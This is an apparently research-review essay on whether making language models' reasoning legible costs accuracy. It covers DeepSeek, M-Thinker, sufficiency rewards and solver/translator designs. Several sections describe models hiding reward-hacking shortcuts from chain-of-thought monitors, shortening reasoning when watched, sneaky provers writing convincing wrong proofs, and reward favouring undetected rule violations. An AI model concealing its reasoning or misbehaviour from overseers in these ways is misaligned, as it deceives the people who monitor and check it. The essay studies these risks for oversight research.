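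Developers' own reports on recent models suggest some decline in legibility. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than its earlier models', with more jargon. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the general style from an online tool that translates Claude models' language into ordinary English. The tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". A programmer could work out the original, but it takes longer to read and adds no information. Such dense writing is a much milder problem than gibberish, and it is hard to see why a model would need it to get the right answer.

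Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) is more optimistic. It says that language models tend by default to think in language people can understand, because they first learned from human writing. The company is still preparing for the possibility that chains of thought will stop being useful for monitoring.

The reassuring result from OpenAI's two training runs may already be out of date. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, records lower monitorability than in earlier models. Astra solves more problems without writing down its reasoning, and when it knows that a monitor is reading, it sometimes shortens its reasoning disproportionately while misbehaving. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability. It denies training against the monitor and says that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. *Astra is hard to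 monitor* disputes this explanation, arguing that the drop is larger than the earlier trend would predict.

Astra's reasoning seems harder to monitor mainly because there is less of it. Rewriting a short chain of thought in plainer words would not restore steps the model never wrote down. Someone who only wants to check Astra's answers could still ask for a full written justification.

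## Whether better training methods remove the cost

A developer who finds a model's reasoning unreadable can change the training, either by rewarding clear writing as well as right answers or by training the model on readable examples first. Several groups have tried this, but their results show whether there is a legibility tax only if they also trained the same model for correctness alone, and some did not. The groups also meant quite different things by "readable".

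### DeepSeek's language reward

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained before R1, came close to correctness-only training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company rewarded a pretrained model for right answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

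DeepSeek made two changes for R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Then, during reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. If the reasoning should be in English and 90 of its 100 words are English, this reward is 0.9.

R1 did a little better than R1-Zero on AIME, at 79.8%, and worse on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 75.8%. But R1 had several further stages of training, so these differences don't isolate the effect of making its reasoning readable. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports a better test. DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The model trained without the reward mixed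 languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the model to one language, left its AIME performance about the same, and made it slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

The supplement gives these results only as curves, but the axes show their scale. The programming axis covers 12 percentage points, so the loss was smaller than that. The language axis starts at 86%, so even the model without the reward apparently wrote mostly in one language. DeepSeek therefore seems to have lost a little accuracy to fix a fairly small problem. Both versions of the model had already learned from the readable examples, so DeepSeek did not test the effect of those examples separately.

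Keeping to one language is also only a small part of making an answer checkable. The solution to the frog problem is tedious to check even though it is entirely in English, and a solution in perfect English can still be wrong.

### M-Thinker and the choice of baseline

Some reasoning models switch to English when the question is in another language, so someone who reads only Korean cannot follow the reasoning. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reported almost complete language consistency, together with better scores, for a model called M-Thinker. In training, the model received a reward of −1 for any response that was not wholly in the language of the question. A correct answer in the right language earned between 1 and 2, depending on how closely its intermediate results matched those in the model's own English solution to the same problem.

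Zhang and colleagues trained versions of several sizes and tested them in ten languages on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems. The table gives averages over the ten languages for two of the sizes:

| | 7B: right language | 7B: accuracy | 1.5B: right language | 1.5B: accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 25.6% | 58.6% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| Trained for accuracy alone | 18.2% | 65.4% | 15.5% | 50.0% |
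| M-Thinker, first round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 91.8% | 39.9% |
| M-Thinker, second round | 95.5% | 65.0% | 89.5% | 44.6% |

M-Thinker is better than the models it started from, but the legibility tax is the gap between it and models trained on the same data for accuracy alone. After the first round of training, the larger M-Thinker model scored 6.6 points below its accuracy-only counterpart, and the smaller one scored 10.1 points below. A second round nearly closed the gap for the larger model, but the accuracy-only models had no second round, so some of that recovery may come from the extra training.

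Much of the loss probably comes from making the models reason in languages they handle less well, more than from making them write clearly. On Korean questions, the larger M-Thinker was 13 points less accurate after one round of training than the accuracy-only model, which never kept to Korean. On English questions, it was only 1.3 points less accurate. A Korean reader still faces the full loss in accuracy.

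The reward for matching the English solution recovered part of the loss. In the smaller model, the language requirement alone lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 35.8%, and adding the matching reward raised it to 39.9%. That may not hold for other models. *LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied M-Thinker's method to different starting models and counted an answer only if it was both correct and in the right language. With a 7-billion-parameter model, M-Thinker's method scored 24.4% on MMATH, while a simple language reward scored 26.3%.

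Fan and colleagues' own method reached 28.6%. Early in training, it shows the model part of a worked solution in the language of the question, then gradually withdraws this help. Their combined score can't be used to measure the legibility tax, because a model trained only for accuracy fails the language half of the test. On English questions, where the language requirement hardly matters, the accuracy-only model scored 30.9%, the model with the plain language reward 30.2%, and the model trained with their method 32.1%. These differences don't suggest a large loss of accuracy.

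The consistency figures for M-Thinker are also somewhat too high, because they come from an automatic language detector. People who read a sample of responses from the second-round models found mixed languages in 7% of those from the larger model and 29% of those from the smaller one.

### Whether the reasoning leads to the answer

A language detector can't tell whether reasoning makes sense. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a measure closer to legibility, which they call sufficiency of reasoning. It asks whether the reasoning leads clearly to one answer without help from the question. They score it as follows:

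1. Delete the model's final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning.
2. Have another model, GPT-4o-mini, follow what remains to an answer, once with the question in view and once without.
3. Give the reasoning 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they do not.

The short solution to Kim and Lee's library problem shows how this can catch a missing step. The working gives 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today but never adds them. A reader who sees the question, which asks for the total, would probably answer 168, while a reader who sees only the working might stop at 126. The two answers would then differ, so the solution would score 0.

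Their second measure, causal importance of reasoning, is about whether the model uses what it writes. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens and force the model to answer. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Causal importance is

(1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T,

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A model that is 90% sure of its answer from the first word and is still 90% sure at the end scores 0, because the reasoning changed nothing. This is a form of faithfulness, which Kirchner and colleagues deliberately set aside, so sufficiency is the more relevant measure here.

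Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for correctness on 40 tasks, with 20,000 examples of each. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded problems, and included solving small sudokus, counting letters and rotating grids of numbers. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance on 19. If the model reasoned clearly on a task before training, it tended to do so afterwards too.

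The decline seems to have happened mostly where the model did not need to reason in writing. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer immediately on the same tasks. On tasks where both measures had ended up below 0.15, the model that wrote out its reasoning was on average about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered immediately. On the other tasks, written reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

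Solutions here became short and empty, whereas in OpenAI's experiment they became long and garbled. The poor reasoning did not improve accuracy on these tasks, so there is no obvious reason why better reasoning should reduce it.

On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, correctness-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. Yet one solution that Yu and colleagues give as an example of clearer reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. A careful reader should reject this reasoning, even though a reader could easily follow it to the right answer.

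### A few examples, or an added reward

Yu and colleagues then tried two ways to improve the reasoning. The first resembles DeepSeek's use of readable examples. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen almost to zero, had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions as if for a student, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning in those solutions but not the answers. Ordinary correctness-only training followed. These are the approximate results at the end:

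| Worked examples | Sufficiency | Causal importance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| none | below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.45–0.5 | 0.18–0.28 |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Two examples can't teach a model much about a task, yet the smallest sets had a striking effect, so the model could probably already write fuller reasoning and only needed to start. Training that rewarded only correctness then strengthened the habit. This supports the suggestion that a model that starts out writing clearly may keep doing so, although OpenAI's model did not.

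Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. This goes against DeepSeek's worry that imitation limits what a model can learn, at least for a small model on tasks it does badly. But it isn't good evidence of a negative tax, because the examples came from a stronger model and showed how to do the tasks, so they could have raised accuracy even if readability hadn't been a goal.

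The second remedy needs no examples, and it is the more direct test of the tax. Yu and colleagues trained the model with the reward

correctness + α × sufficiency,

and, in separate runs, with causal importance in place of sufficiency. The best results came with α = 1. Each reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as with correctness-only training.

With α = 1, a wrong solution that leads clearly to its answer earns a reward of 1, the same as a right but unclear one. The reward therefore doesn't meet the requirement of Theorem 1 in the OpenAI paper that every right solution earn more than every wrong one. Accuracy may have held up because clarity was easy to achieve. If a model can make nearly all its solutions clear, differences in reward come mainly from correctness. OpenAI's prover had a harder task if, as seems likely, its small verifier failed to recognise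 many right solutions.

A model could inflate this reward by copying the question into its reasoning. The reader not given the question would then see it, and the two answers would agree more often. To check for this, Yu and colleagues also scored the reasoning after removing every paraphrase of the question as well as the answer. Training with the added reward still raised these stricter scores, so the model had learned to do more than repeat the question.

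The evidence for equal accuracy is weaker for sufficiency than for causal importance. Yu and colleagues repeated the causal importance training three more times and again found similar final accuracy, though the model trained only for correctness learned faster at first. They could not afford to repeat the sufficiency training, because every attempt required calls to GPT-4o-mini. The sufficiency result matters most for legibility, and without repeated runs, a tax of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

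Sufficiency is also a permissive measure, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't require every necessary step, and it compares the reader's two answers with each other rather than with the correct answer. In one solution, the model trained for sufficiency tries to work out how many swaps are needed to make the digits of 11111000000 alternate. It counts ten swaps for each of two possible patterns and concludes that the answer is −1 because the counts are equal. Anyone can see that this reasoning leads to −1, but it makes no sense, and three swaps are enough.

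The reader in these tests was also a strong model. Yu and colleagues recommend using a very strong one, whereas OpenAI's verifier was far smaller than its prover. Hiding the question stops a strong reader from solving the problem itself, but it doesn't show that a weak reader could follow the text. Yu and colleagues used no human judges and no solutions written to deceive, and their largest trained model had 7 billion parameters.

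### Rewarding the steps

An older idea is to grade each step of a solution instead of only the answer. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school math. Grading only the answers gave similar accuracy with less labelling, but keeping errors out of the reasoning behind right answers required grading the steps or using a model that imitated such grading. With their best method, 3.4% of solutions with right answers contained reasoning errors, down from 14.0% in earlier work.

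*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) trained one reward model on human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers. The model trained on steps was better at picking out correct solutions to MATH problems, which the paper called a negative alignment tax. This result applies only to choosing among solutions. The model that wrote them was not trained by reinforcement on the step judgements, so the experiment could not show whether clearer writing would make it more or less accurate.

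DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to train R1-Zero because it found that models learned to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, whether the reward models graded answers or steps. But two methods from 2026 reward the quality of reasoning, with higher reported accuracy.

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, used a small classifier that labels each sentence by its role in an argument, such as claim, evidence or self-check. The score is high when most sentences have a clear role and when they follow one another well, for example when evidence leads to a claim. Repeated hesitation lowers it. Kim and Yang added this score to the reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on GSM8K:

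| | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Starting model | 74.75% |
| Reward for accuracy and length | 77.86% |
| Reward for accuracy, length and TRACE | 84.69% |

The baseline for this apparent negative tax of almost 7 points was not trained for correctness alone. Training also rewarded both models for longer reasoning, with a target of more than 30 sentences. Kim and Yang did this to keep length equal, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of TRACE. But grade-school problems seldom need 30 sentences, and a model trained for accuracy alone might have scored above 77.86%.

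The TRACE score is also partly a measure of correctness. Kim and Yang tried every arrangement of good and bad transitions between sentences and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on 39 benchmarks, including GSM8K. A reward built this way may well help a model reach right answers, but that would be little evidence that the model had become easier to check. When they rewarded TRACE and length without accuracy, the model wrote well-organised reasoning unrelated to the facts of the problem. They also concede that fluent reasoning from a false premise can score highly.

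Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, tested whether reasoning is useful to another model. In their method, TraceLift, one model writes the reasoning and a second model, which does not change during training, uses it to produce the answer or program. The reward is

0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift.

Success is whether the second model's answer is right. Quality is a score from a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from versions with planted errors. Uplift is how much more often the second model succeeds with the reasoning than without it. If it succeeds in one attempt out of three without the reasoning and in all three with it, the uplift is 2/3. Polished reasoning that doesn't help adds nothing to the second term, and reasoning that makes the second model succeed less often lowers the reward.

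The baseline is fairer than the one for TRACE, because Han and colleagues trained the same model for the same number of steps with a reward for success alone. They also averaged over three runs. But the size of the gain depends on how much of the model they trained. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, first with a small set of added weights and then with all the weights:

| | Success only | TraceLift | Gain |
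|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, added weights | 64.7% | 69.2% | 4.5 |
| Mathematics, all weights | 66.2% | 68.0% | 1.8 |
| Programming, added weights | 52.3% | 54.9% | 2.6 |
| Programming, all weights | 57.9% | 60.3% | 2.4 |

Part of the larger gain in mathematics came from a weak baseline. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, TraceLift was 21 points ahead when Han and colleagues trained only the added weights, but less than 6 points ahead when they trained all the weights. In mathematics, TraceLift with the added weights was still 4.6 points ahead when the trained model also wrote the final answers, so the gains do not depend on having a second model at test time.

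TraceLift also had advantages unrelated to readability. Its reward model was trained on 6,000 sets of good and flawed reasoning, half of them based on GSM8K problems. It also used several extra attempts by the second model to judge each piece of reasoning, which gives a finer measure of correctness than a single success or failure. A baseline that spent the same computing on repeated attempts, without the quality score, would show how much of the result those attempts explain.

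Han and colleagues tested the quality score without uplift on programming tasks. When they rewarded reasoning for looking good, whether or not it helped, accuracy was 51.55%, slightly below the 52.28% from rewarding success alone. Accuracy improved only when the reward also depended on whether the reasoning helped.

The legibility tax is negative only if training makes a model more accurate and its solutions at least as easy to check. Neither paper tested whether judges could tell the trained model's right solutions from its wrong ones. TraceLift's reasoning was shorter, averaging 136 tokens against 166, which might help a hurried reader. But the second model came from the same family as the first, and reasoning that helps a similar model may be less useful to a person or a much weaker model.

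### A weaker kind of legibility

The size of the cost seems to depend on what a method demands, as this comparison of the main results suggests:

| Training | What it demanded of the text | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek's language reward | Words in one language | Same model without the reward | About 0 in mathematics, slightly negative in programming |
| Zhang and colleagues, first round | The language of the question throughout | Accuracy alone | −6.6 and −10.1 |
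| Yu and colleagues, sufficiency reward | A clear path to some answer | Correctness alone | About 0 |
| Kim and Yang | A well-ordered argument | Accuracy and length | +6.8 |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Quality and usefulness to a similar model | Success alone | +1.8 to +4.5 |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A small verifier can tell right from wrong, even when the prover tries to fool it | Correctness alone | About −20 |

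The models and tasks differ too much to rank the methods by the last column. Still, only the OpenAI experiment trained against solutions written to deceive. The others reward features that a convincing wrong solution can share with a right one, such as a single language, an orderly argument or a clear path to the answer. They therefore address at most the completeness side of checkability and do not test soundness.

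The loss of accuracy could come from requiring soundness. A model only has to write down some steps to give a clear path to an answer. But it may have to avoid methods that a weak verifier can't follow, even when they work, so that the verifier can reject subtle errors. The newer results are therefore consistent with the 2024 legibility tax, but they count against the broader claim that any gain in readability must reduce accuracy, since Yu and colleagues made reasoning more complete with little or no apparent loss of accuracy.

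They also leave open the possibility that a method that sacrifices little accuracy would have been good enough. Nobody has given human judges equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a model trained for sufficiency and from the same model trained for correctness alone. If the judges did much better with the first model's solutions, even when a sneaky prover had written the wrong ones, most of the 20-point loss in accuracy would seem to come from OpenAI's method. If they were just as easily fooled, a developer who wanted checkable answers from a single model would still need something like checkability training, and would probably still have to accept lower accuracy.

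## The case for separating the solver from the explainer

In discussing their results, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer who wants answers that are both accurate and checkable could divide the work between two models. One would learn to reach right answers by whatever reasoning works, and the other would learn to turn that reasoning into a justification that people can follow. Kim and Lee, who later trained such a pair, call them the solver and the translator. On the frog problem, the solver could add the weights in any order, start again and repeat itself, while the translator would write only the short addition.

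Kirchner and colleagues give two reasons for separating the solver from the explainer rather than training the working itself to be legible. They think any pressure on the chain of thought may limit the model's accuracy, and may also worsen deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its intent. If a verifier reads the working and gives a low score to anything suspicious, training teaches the model to leave suspicious things out of the text, but the model may go on doing them. This second reason would favour separation even if there were no legibility tax.

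### Shoggoth and Face

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar division called "Shoggoth and Face". A popular cartoon shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. According to The RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, the blogger Scott Alexander developed the cartoon into a theory in January 2023. In his theory, the creature is the raw model, which can imitate many characters, and the mask is the helpful assistant that later training selects.

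Kokotajlo proposes splitting the system into two models, the Shoggoth and the Face. The Shoggoth writes the reasoning, and the Face reads it and writes the answer. People judge only the answer, so tact, flattery and other ways of pleasing them should develop in the Face rather than the Shoggoth. Developers can read the Shoggoth's text to see how the system reached its answer. Kokotajlo also suggests a third model that would paraphrase the reasoning along the way, to break up any code hidden in the choice of words.

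Kirchner and colleagues want users to read the translator's justification, while Kokotajlo wants overseers to read the Shoggoth's reasoning.

A research note, *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, used Kokotajlo's division in training experiments and called the models "Mind" and "Face". *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* had shown that training a model only on its outputs can also make its reasoning conceal bad behaviour. Separate models help with this problem because changing the weights that write the answer no longer changes the weights that write the reasoning. But the Mind's reasoning still affects what the Face writes. If developers penalise answers that mention a shortcut, reasoning that mentions it earns less reward on average because it makes such answers more likely, so the Mind learns to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning.

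The note's remedy is to remove the penalty from the Mind's training. In outline, reinforcement learning ordinarily changes the Mind's weights in proportion to

(task reward − output penalty) × ∇ log P(reasoning | problem),

where ∇ log P is the direction in which to adjust the weights to make that reasoning more likely. Without the penalty, only success at the task reinforces the Mind's reasoning, while the Face still learns from both. With these two changes, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports reasoning that was easier to monitor, and task performance at least as good as with ordinary training in two of three settings.

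Kirchner and colleagues' version would avoid the problem more simply, because the solver finishes its training before the translator starts. The problem would return if anyone later trained the solver on how people respond to the translator's text.

### The argument as five premises

The case for a solver and a translator can be written as five premises:

1. Training for checkability costs accuracy because it constrains the working.
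2. Explaining a solution is easier than finding it.
3. Every right answer has a justification that the checker can follow.
4. The translator will not make wrong answers persuasive.
5. The solver's working stays informative if developers leave it alone.

Kirchner and colleagues do not present their proposal this way, and they did not test any of it. The premises also do not all support the same conclusion. Watching for misbehaviour depends heavily on informative working, while checking answers requires it only to the extent that the translator needs it.

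### Was the working really the constraint?

The accuracy loss in OpenAI's experiment could have come from the shared weights, the reward that put persuasion first or the weak verifier, so the experiment does not establish that requiring readable working caused it. The prover also performed strongly with a verifier of its own size, even though its working and its proof were still the same text.

*Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* gives a more general argument for the premise. It describes an imagined researcher who wants more capable models and thinks human-readable text is surely not the most efficient way to express thoughts. This intuition is plausible, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses on any particular task by using readable text.

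Separation may work even if the premise is false. The solver is trained only for correctness, so it is as accurate as the baseline model researchers use to measure the tax. If the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the two together give the same answers as the solver alone, and the legibility tax is zero whatever caused the loss in OpenAI's experiment. The premise matters more for a simpler remedy, letting a single model reason privately before it writes its proof. That would help only if constraints on the model's working caused the loss.

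But the arithmetic guarantees only accuracy. If OpenAI's prover lost accuracy because the verifier failed to recognise some right solutions, a translator could have the same problem, because it would have to satisfy the same verifier. Suppose the solver gets 80 of 100 problems right, but the verifier can follow a justification for only 60 of those. Someone who acts only on accepted answers gets 60 right answers, about what OpenAI's checkability-trained model achieved. The loss is now in completeness instead of accuracy, because the verifier rejects the other 20 right answers. Those answers still exist, which is an improvement, but somebody with more time or skill has to separate them from the rejected wrong ones.

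### Is explaining easier than finding?

Sometimes an answer is clearly easier to explain than to find. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial division can mean trying 22 primes before reaching 83. The explanation is just 83 × 97 = 8,051, which a reader can check with one multiplication.

8,053 is different because it is prime. The elementary way to show this is to list 24 primes that do not divide it, which is the same work as finding it out. Large primes have much shorter proofs, but these use number theory that the reader may not know. When the answer is that something doesn't exist, the explanation can easily be as long as the search.

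Explaining an answer can be harder than finding it. Amit and colleagues' small model nearly always gave the right greatest common divisor, but without intermediate steps it often failed to prove that its answer was correct. For example, it is easier to see that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 than to find the integers that prove it.

How hard the translator's job is therefore depends on what the solver's working contains. If all the necessary steps are there among false starts and repetitions, the translator has to choose them and put them in order, which should be much easier than solving the problem. If the solver reached the answer without writing the steps down, the translator has to solve the problem again, with the answer as a hint. The hint helps a good deal, because the translator can work backwards and discard any argument that ends elsewhere, but it helps just as much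 in constructing an argument for a wrong answer.

The translator also has to understand the solver's reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that small models got little help from the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, so a cheap translator might fail where people most need a readable explanation. A copy of the solver is the obvious alternative, since its knowledge and ability would match the solver's. It would cost more to run, but that might still be better than losing accuracy.

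### Does every right answer have a justification?

Kirchner and colleagues compare their training to learning to verify problems in NP, which are yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a fairly short proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90 is one such problem, and the number 83 is the proof. The premise is in effect that the questions people ask language models are like this.

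Kirchner and colleagues concede that recognising a face is hard to explain in a way a reader can check. A translator could write that the person in a photograph has a narrow nose, wide-set eyes and a scar on the chin, and all of this might be true, but it would also be true of many other people. A reader who accepted the identification because of that justification would not have checked the answer.

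In such a case, one can check the model's record. If it has identified 999 out of 1,000 known faces correctly, that is a good reason to believe the next identification, provided the next photograph is like the others. People judge an experienced radiologist or wine taster the same way. But one can't use the record to tell which particular answer is wrong, which is the purpose of a checkable solution.

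Most practical questions can be checked in part, like a factorisation, and rest in part on judgement, like recognising a face. A recommendation to replace a bridge may depend on a load calculation that anyone with training can repeat, and also on an engineer's sense that the corrosion looks worse than the measurements suggest. A translator could make the calculation clear. To be honest about the corrosion, it would have to say that the conclusion depends on a judgement, even though a verifier would probably score a confident argument higher.

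The premise also depends on the checker, as the Riemann proof illustrates, and a checker who can ask questions may follow more. Kirchner and colleagues propose letting the verifier talk to the prover over several rounds, as a user of ChatGPT can. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak verifier who can question a powerful prover can check claims that seem to have no short written proof. In one version of the proposal, a "mind-changing" game for yes-or-no predictions, the prover alternately tries to convince the verifier that the answer is yes and that it is no. Kirchner and colleagues did not try this game, and questions seem unlikely to help much with faces.

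### Would the translator defend wrong answers?

This seems to be the weakest premise. A translator that must justify whatever the solver answered acts as the sneaky prover whenever the solver is wrong. If the solver is right 80% of the time, one in five of the translator's justifications will be for a wrong answer. If training rewards the translator for convincing readers whether or not the answer is right, it will also get better at defending wrong answers.

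The damage can be considerable. Suppose again that the solver is right on 80 problems out of 100, and that a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers, or 72:

| Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 95% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 80% |

In the last row, accepted answers are no more reliable than the solver's answers in general, so the justifications are useless. They may be harmful if they make people more confident.

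OpenAI's sneaky prover illustrates how subtle such defences can become. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the prover's solutions. Over successive rounds, the average rating rose but the lowest rating stayed very low, so the solutions were becoming sound almost everywhere except at one point. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people with limited time still judged a fairly high share of these solutions correctly, but the share fell from round to round.

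This is somewhat reassuring for mathematics, because any derivation of a wrong answer to a well-posed problem must contain a bad step, and a checker that examines each step separately may find it. A wrong argument from judgement may contain no bad step, just as the description of the face could be accurate in every detail and still belong to the wrong person.

Developers could try to weaken the translator's tendency to defend mistakes. During training they usually know the right answers, so they can reward persuasion only when the answer is right. They could also let the translator report that it found no justification. Users would then get a useful warning instead of an answer, and an accurate measurement of the tax would have to count those missing answers. Kim and Lee instead train the verifier against translators that deliberately defend wrong answers.

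Another possibility is to give the judge two arguments. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to "consultancy", in which a judge hears one adviser, who defends the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. A translator is a similar adviser, but it defends the right answer as often as the solver finds it. Kirchner and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael and colleagues in which human judges did better with debate, where advisers argue for competing answers. They also cite Parrish and colleagues, who found that debate did not help people with limited time to answer hard reading questions. A second argument takes more time to read, and OpenAI's judges had only 45 seconds.

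### Does working stay informative if left alone?

The best recent evidence of what happens when training interferes with a model's written reasoning comes from a Google training run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended.

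Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 36.4% of the shortcuts it took, up from 11.2%.

If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging the run by the words the model used would have thought it was going well.

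In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, and that reasoning can stay informative without that pressure. However, the run was small, and no production model came out of it.

Google's penalty also targeted shortcuts, whereas checkability training rewards solutions that are convincing to a verifier. Rewarding plain language need not teach a model to conceal anything, but a verifier that scores the whole text can easily reward concealment along with clarity. For example, writing "this step is a guess" is clear and honest, but it also makes the solution less convincing.

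OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on either model's chain of thought. It cites OpenAI's finding that models under pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. GPT-5.6-Luna later graded the larger model's reasoning as clear and nearly complete, which is fairly encouraging. A strong translator could probably work from such text, even if small models struggle with it.

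But leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation of the safety rules. Suppose success earns 1 and a detected violation loses 1. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them, and the monitor catches 20% of violations, then keeping the rules earns 0.5 on average and breaking them earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

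When breaking the rules earns more reward than following them, training can reinforce reasoning that excuses breaking them, even if nobody graded the reasoning. The text would still be easy to read, but it would be a rationalisation, and a translator that took it at face value would pass it on. This argument from incentives shows what training can favour, but not how often that happens.

The working could also become less informative because there is less of it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say the chance to monitor reasoning in human language may be "fragile", and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, co-author Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since warned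 against a race into unmonitorability, during a debate about whether his company's model Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI denies having trained Astra against a monitor. If that is right, and the decline came from greater capability, then avoiding such training was not enough to preserve the visible working.

A solver doesn't have to reason in words. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* is mainly about the possibility that a model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers inside the network. Anyone who thinks readable text is inefficient has a reason to build such a solver. Its translator would have no text to translate, so it would have to reconstruct an argument from the answer alone or learn to interpret the numbers.

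Developers may not know in advance how far to trust a model's chain of thought. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its own, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also change it to suit a reader, although having the ability does not show that the model uses it this way.

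### Checking an answer and knowing where it came from

A translator could make every answer checkable without helping people understand the solver. Suppose a solver finds a file with the answers to its test and copies from it that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. The translator then writes the correct proof, −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Anyone can use the proof to verify the answer, but it doesn't show that the solver copied the answer from a file.

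That is fine for someone who only needs the number, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to give the solver harder problems, because its success on the test is not evidence that it can find greatest common divisors. How a solver reached an answer also differs from why it chose that answer over another. For instance, a piece of software can have several correct designs, and a proof that the chosen one works does not show whether the solver chose it because it also makes a later break-in easier.

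When one model writes a single text, that text at least comes from the process that produced the answer, although it may misrepresent that process. A translator is a different model that writes its justification afterwards, so a clear justification is no evidence that the solver reasoned clearly or honestly. Developers who also want to know how the solver reasoned would have to keep its original working and have overseers or monitoring models read it, as Kokotajlo intended, while users read the justification. Each text can then serve its own readers without a reward for one spoiling the other. This is an advantage over training a single text to be checkable, but only as long as the original working remains informative about the solver's reasoning.

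### Separation in practice

Some AI products already show users a summary in place of the reasoning. In the model card for its open models, OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise the chains of thought before showing them to users. Its reason is different from the legibility tax. OpenAI did not restrict the chains of thought, so they can contain invented content or language that breaks its safety policies.

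A summary, like a translation, gives readers a different text from the one used to solve the problem. But it can accurately describe what the model tried and still omit the step a reader needs to check the result. For example, "The model compared two methods and found that they agreed" is readable and perhaps true, but it doesn't let anyone verify the answer. A good justification may leave out both the comparison and the failed attempts.

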